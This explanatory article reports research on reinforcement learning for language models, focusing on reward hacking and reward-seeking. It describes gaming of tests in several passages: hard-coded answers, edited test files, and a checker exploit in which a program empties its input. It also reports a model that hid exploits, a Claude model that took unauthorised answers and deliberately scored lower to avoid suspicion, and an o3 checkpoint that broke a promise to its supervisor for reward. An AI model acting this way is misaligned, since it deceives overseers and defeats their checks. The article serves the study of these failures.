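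The 55% figure for post-training is uncertain. With 7% for pretraining, it leaves 38% of compute for everything else, including serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. The estimates cover different years and companies, so they don't contradict each other. But if serving users still took half of all compute in late 2026, post-training could not reach 55%.

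Some of the money also pays for things other than learning from rewards, including the memory that long rollouts need and the language models that grade work no test can check, according to Lambert. Lambert also cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20% to the cost of running those models. Repository tasks also need containers, and Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated environments to train and evaluate Kimi K3.

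The returns on reinforcement learning are harder to measure than the spending on it. SemiAnalysis says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress. If so, the large rise in contest ratings from o1 to o3 needed no new pretraining. Cognition's SWE-1.6 allows a closer comparison for repository work because it used the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5. Cognition trained it with an improved recipe and infrastructure that could supply about a hundred times as much compute, and a checkpoint from partway through the run scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

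## When passing the tests is not doing the task

An agent trained to repair software usually earns its reward when the project's tests pass. Tests check only part of what the user wants, so the agent can raise its pass rate without properly repairing the software. Researchers call this reward hacking. In coding, it ranges from hard-coding the expected answers to rewriting the test files.

More broadly, reinforcement learning may teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and produce that, whether or not the user wants it. In July 2026 researchers reported signs that this tendency had grown during the training of OpenAI's o3. A later attempt to find the same effect in an open model failed.

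### What a test suite leaves out

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The test suite tries four years and expects true for 2000 and 2024, and false for 1900 and 2023. This program passes all four tests and earns the full reward:

`return year in (2000, 2024)`

So does this one, which is right for every year from 1900 to 2099 but wrong for 2100:

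`return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`

Extra tests are much more likely to catch the first program than the second. Of the 201 years from 1900 to 2100, 49 are leap years, and the first program gets 154 of the 201 right. Ten more tests on years chosen at random from this range would catch it about 93% of the time. They would catch the second program only about 5% of the time, because 2100 is the only year in the range that it gets wrong. A programmer who knew the leap-year rule would reject either program after reading one line of its code.

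In a real project, tests also say little about whether other people can read and maintain the code, which FrontierCode tries to measure.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in logic tasks, where a model sees labelled examples and has to state the rule behind them. Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for the rule and instead listed the label for each example. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the labels were right.

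### Attacking the checker

More tests don't help if the model can interfere with the testing. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems built to study this. It has 26 kinds of exploit, each with a checker vulnerable to it, and a secure checker for comparison. The simplest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the model's program can change the input it was given, which the checker also uses to compute the expected answer.

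Suppose the task is to sort a list. The checker runs the program on [3, 1, 2], then sorts that same list to get the expected answer. A program that empties the list and returns it will pass no matter how many lists are tested, because the checker always ends up comparing one empty list with another.

Skill at such exploits can also carry over to other kinds of exploit. After EleutherAI fine-tuned OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on some kinds, the models more often used kinds held out of the training, whether or not the researchers asked them to hack.

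*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in more capable models. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so a developer looking only for implausibly high scores would have missed the cheating.

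### Misbehaviour beyond the coding tasks

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They suggest that such training leads models to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate goals. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports wider misalignment alongside reward hacking in the open model Olmo-7b, so the effect is not confined to one company's models.

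One remedy is inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that the hack no longer goes against them. For example, the prompt might tell the model that special-casing the tests is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns the hack, but without learning to disobey. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial fix, citing Dubiński and others (2026), who found that common interventions can hide the wider misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. A developer could then test the model, miss the problem and release it.

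### Hacking a reward and seeking one

A model can exploit a faulty reward without any concept of what a reward is. In a well-known early example of reward hacking, a simulated racing boat learned to spin around collecting points. Reward hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on its conclusion.

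A reward-seeking model may behave well. In one of Meinke's examples, a model notices that it could hard-code the answers to the unit tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and writes a proper solution. Another model writes the same solution without thinking about graders. Both would get the same benchmark score, but the first might cheat if it concluded that nobody was checking.

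Benchmark scores can't show how common reward-seeking is, and a model's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either, because a model can take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had earned part of its reward by keeping track of the grader.

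### Changing what the model expects from its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for a test that doesn't depend on what the model writes. If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour.

To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader favoured list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed this. The documents described only these preferences, so they gave the models no examples of model behaviour to imitate.

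The researchers needed the two parties to disagree because their first attempts, which described only one party's preference, gave misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and began writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that follows its grader's preference might have assumed that users share that preference.

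For each pair of documents, the researchers calculated

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when the preferences are reversed).

If a model writes comprehensions 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows users has a negative gap. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of percentages, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. They repeated the test with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops. They also ran it with OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law in place of users.

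They tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role less thoroughly than the others, and gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader before this training. The method can therefore detect strong preferences, but small gaps are hard to interpret.

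### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o3 more capable, without safety training. They fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for every combination of style, pair of parties and direction, and tested the resulting models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The models' preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew between the first and last checkpoints, averaged over all tasks. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The preference for the grader clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on exercises the models solved as agents, which are closer to real software work.

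Later checkpoints might have been better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The small changes in the other comparisons don't fully rule this out, because better recall of what each party wants could make an existing preference for the grader more visible without creating a preference between users and OpenAI's leadership if the model had none. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the change.

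They also tested a choice with more at stake than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
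|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on the grader. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. But it reasoned that the grader ran unit tests and would fail an unfinished task, so it made the commitment and broke it.

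The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. Its behaviour changed a great deal when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did. A reward-seeking model can therefore look better behaved than its predecessor as long as it expects its grader to reward good behaviour.

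The documents described situations much like the test, which probably made the effect larger. But the late checkpoint also showed the bigger gap in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify figures in a report to regulators.

To see whether reward hacking and reward-seeking go together, the researchers used two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the unit-test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference on comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

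These experiments are good evidence that training on rewards can make a model more responsive to its grader. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the o3 results come from a single run. They also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

People also disagree about what the model is aiming at. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work, and that this motive probably doesn't extend much further. But the commenter still sees evidence that reinforcement learning could make sufficiently capable models seek something like reward, at least in part. The broken promises fit either account, since finishing the task and satisfying the grader usually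 required the same action. The drop to 9% is harder to explain if o3 only wanted to finish the task.

### A failed replication

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3, using its checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. This is a useful test because other researchers can inspect Olmo 3's training, and vigji published the documents, code and results.

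Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker. OpenAI's training may have been longer or more varied, or o3 may have been better at recognising when it was being graded. Olmo's training does seem to have made it more likely to notice tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which differs from its predecessor only in having about three more weeks of RLVR, mentions roughly twice as often that it may be undergoing a test. A model probably has to notice a test before it can try to please the grader, though it can notice one without trying to.

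The method may also have missed the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could simply reflect a poor set-up. Their models sometimes answered direct questions about the documents correctly but failed to use the information while coding. A good control would be to apply the same method to a copy of Olmo 3 trained to hack its tests. If the method detected the change there, the null result for the ordinary model would be much more convincing.

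Like Olmo 3, Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect. Before Redwood's training, its average gap on comprehensions was only 2 points, although Moonshot's models go through extensive reinforcement learning. This figure is also hard to interpret, because an OpenAI grader may have had little relevance to Kimi. Still, the two results together are a reason to doubt Meinke's claim that models now become reward-seekers "pretty convergently".

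### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The type of training may matter as much as the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and others, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A trait is any feature of a model's attempts, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework is meant to replace loose arguments about such changes with measurements. The researchers report that experiments on different reinforcement learning pipelines confirmed the framework.

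A calculation much simpler than the framework shows how such a pressure can work. Let p be the share of attempts that show a trait, and d the difference in average reward between attempts with the trait and attempts without it. The statistical association between trait and reward, their covariance, is

p · (1 − p) · d.

If attempts with a trait earn more reward on average than attempts without it, the update tends to make the trait more common. The effect is weak when the trait is very rare, and it disappears when both kinds of attempt earn the same average reward.

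Suppose a narrow trick raises the average reward by 0.40 in one coding environment and does nothing anywhere else, while thinking about the grader raises it by 0.05 in every environment. Suppose also that both are equally common at the start. If the model trains only in that one environment, the trick has eight times the advantage. If the model divides its training equally among 100 environments, the trick raises the average reward by 0.004, while thinking about the grader still raises it by 0.05. Thinking about the grader has the larger advantage once there are more than eight environments.

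*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. If o3 trained in many more environments than Olmo 3, this could help explain their different results, but nobody has tested that explanation on the two models.

Developers would use varied training environments to make a model's skills more general, but the same variety can also make a habit of pleasing graders more general. Adding environments won't remove the habit if it earns a high reward in the new ones too. Graders that are hard to satisfy without doing the work might remove it, because thinking about the grader would then bring no extra reward.

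### Work that no test can check

Such graders are harder to build for legal memos, financial analysis and other work with no unit tests. Developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for office work that the company trained this way.

One of its example tasks is to write a note telling a board of directors what it can approve immediately and what still needs a lawyer's clearance. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects two of three good answers. Requiring "a useful forecast update" lets all three pass, but also three incomplete answers. Like the four leap-year tests, a vague criterion gives incomplete work the full reward. The company instead names the facts and decisions that the note must keep separate, and leaves the wording open.

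Paper Instruments trained the open model GLM-5.3 Flash with reinforcement learning, which raised its scores on all six office-work benchmarks, by an average of 4.1 points, while the model wrote 6.5% fewer tokens. This suggests that rewards without automatic tests can improve performance. But the gain is modest, and the company chose the benchmarks and reported the results itself. The trained model also outscored Claude Fable 5 on a set of tasks the company designed, at $0.13 per task compared with $8.19, though that comparison may favour a model trained on similar tasks.

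A language model acting as the grader can be fooled too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or with a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. Haiku learned to produce alarming findings, or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

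They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario and reward the better one. This was harder to exploit but still wasn't enough to prevent false alarms, so half of the training in their best version used models with nothing to find. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It also did well on models whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning, although the behaviours planted in its own training came from instructions. This is some evidence that it had learned to investigate, not just to produce what the judge rewarded.

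Even with a good grader, GRPO needs tasks that can be repeated exactly, because it compares several attempts that start from identical conditions. A developer can copy a code repository into as many containers as necessary, but the files, messages and databases around an office task keep changing. Paper Instruments considered and rejected training on records of real users' work, partly because it would have had to rebuild each user's environment exactly. Real requests are also ambiguous. A user who asks about the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a model that sensibly ranked them by market value would lose marks under a rubric based on that user's preference. The company therefore generated all its training tasks artificially, which made them repeatable and easier to grade but removed some of the ambiguity of real office work.
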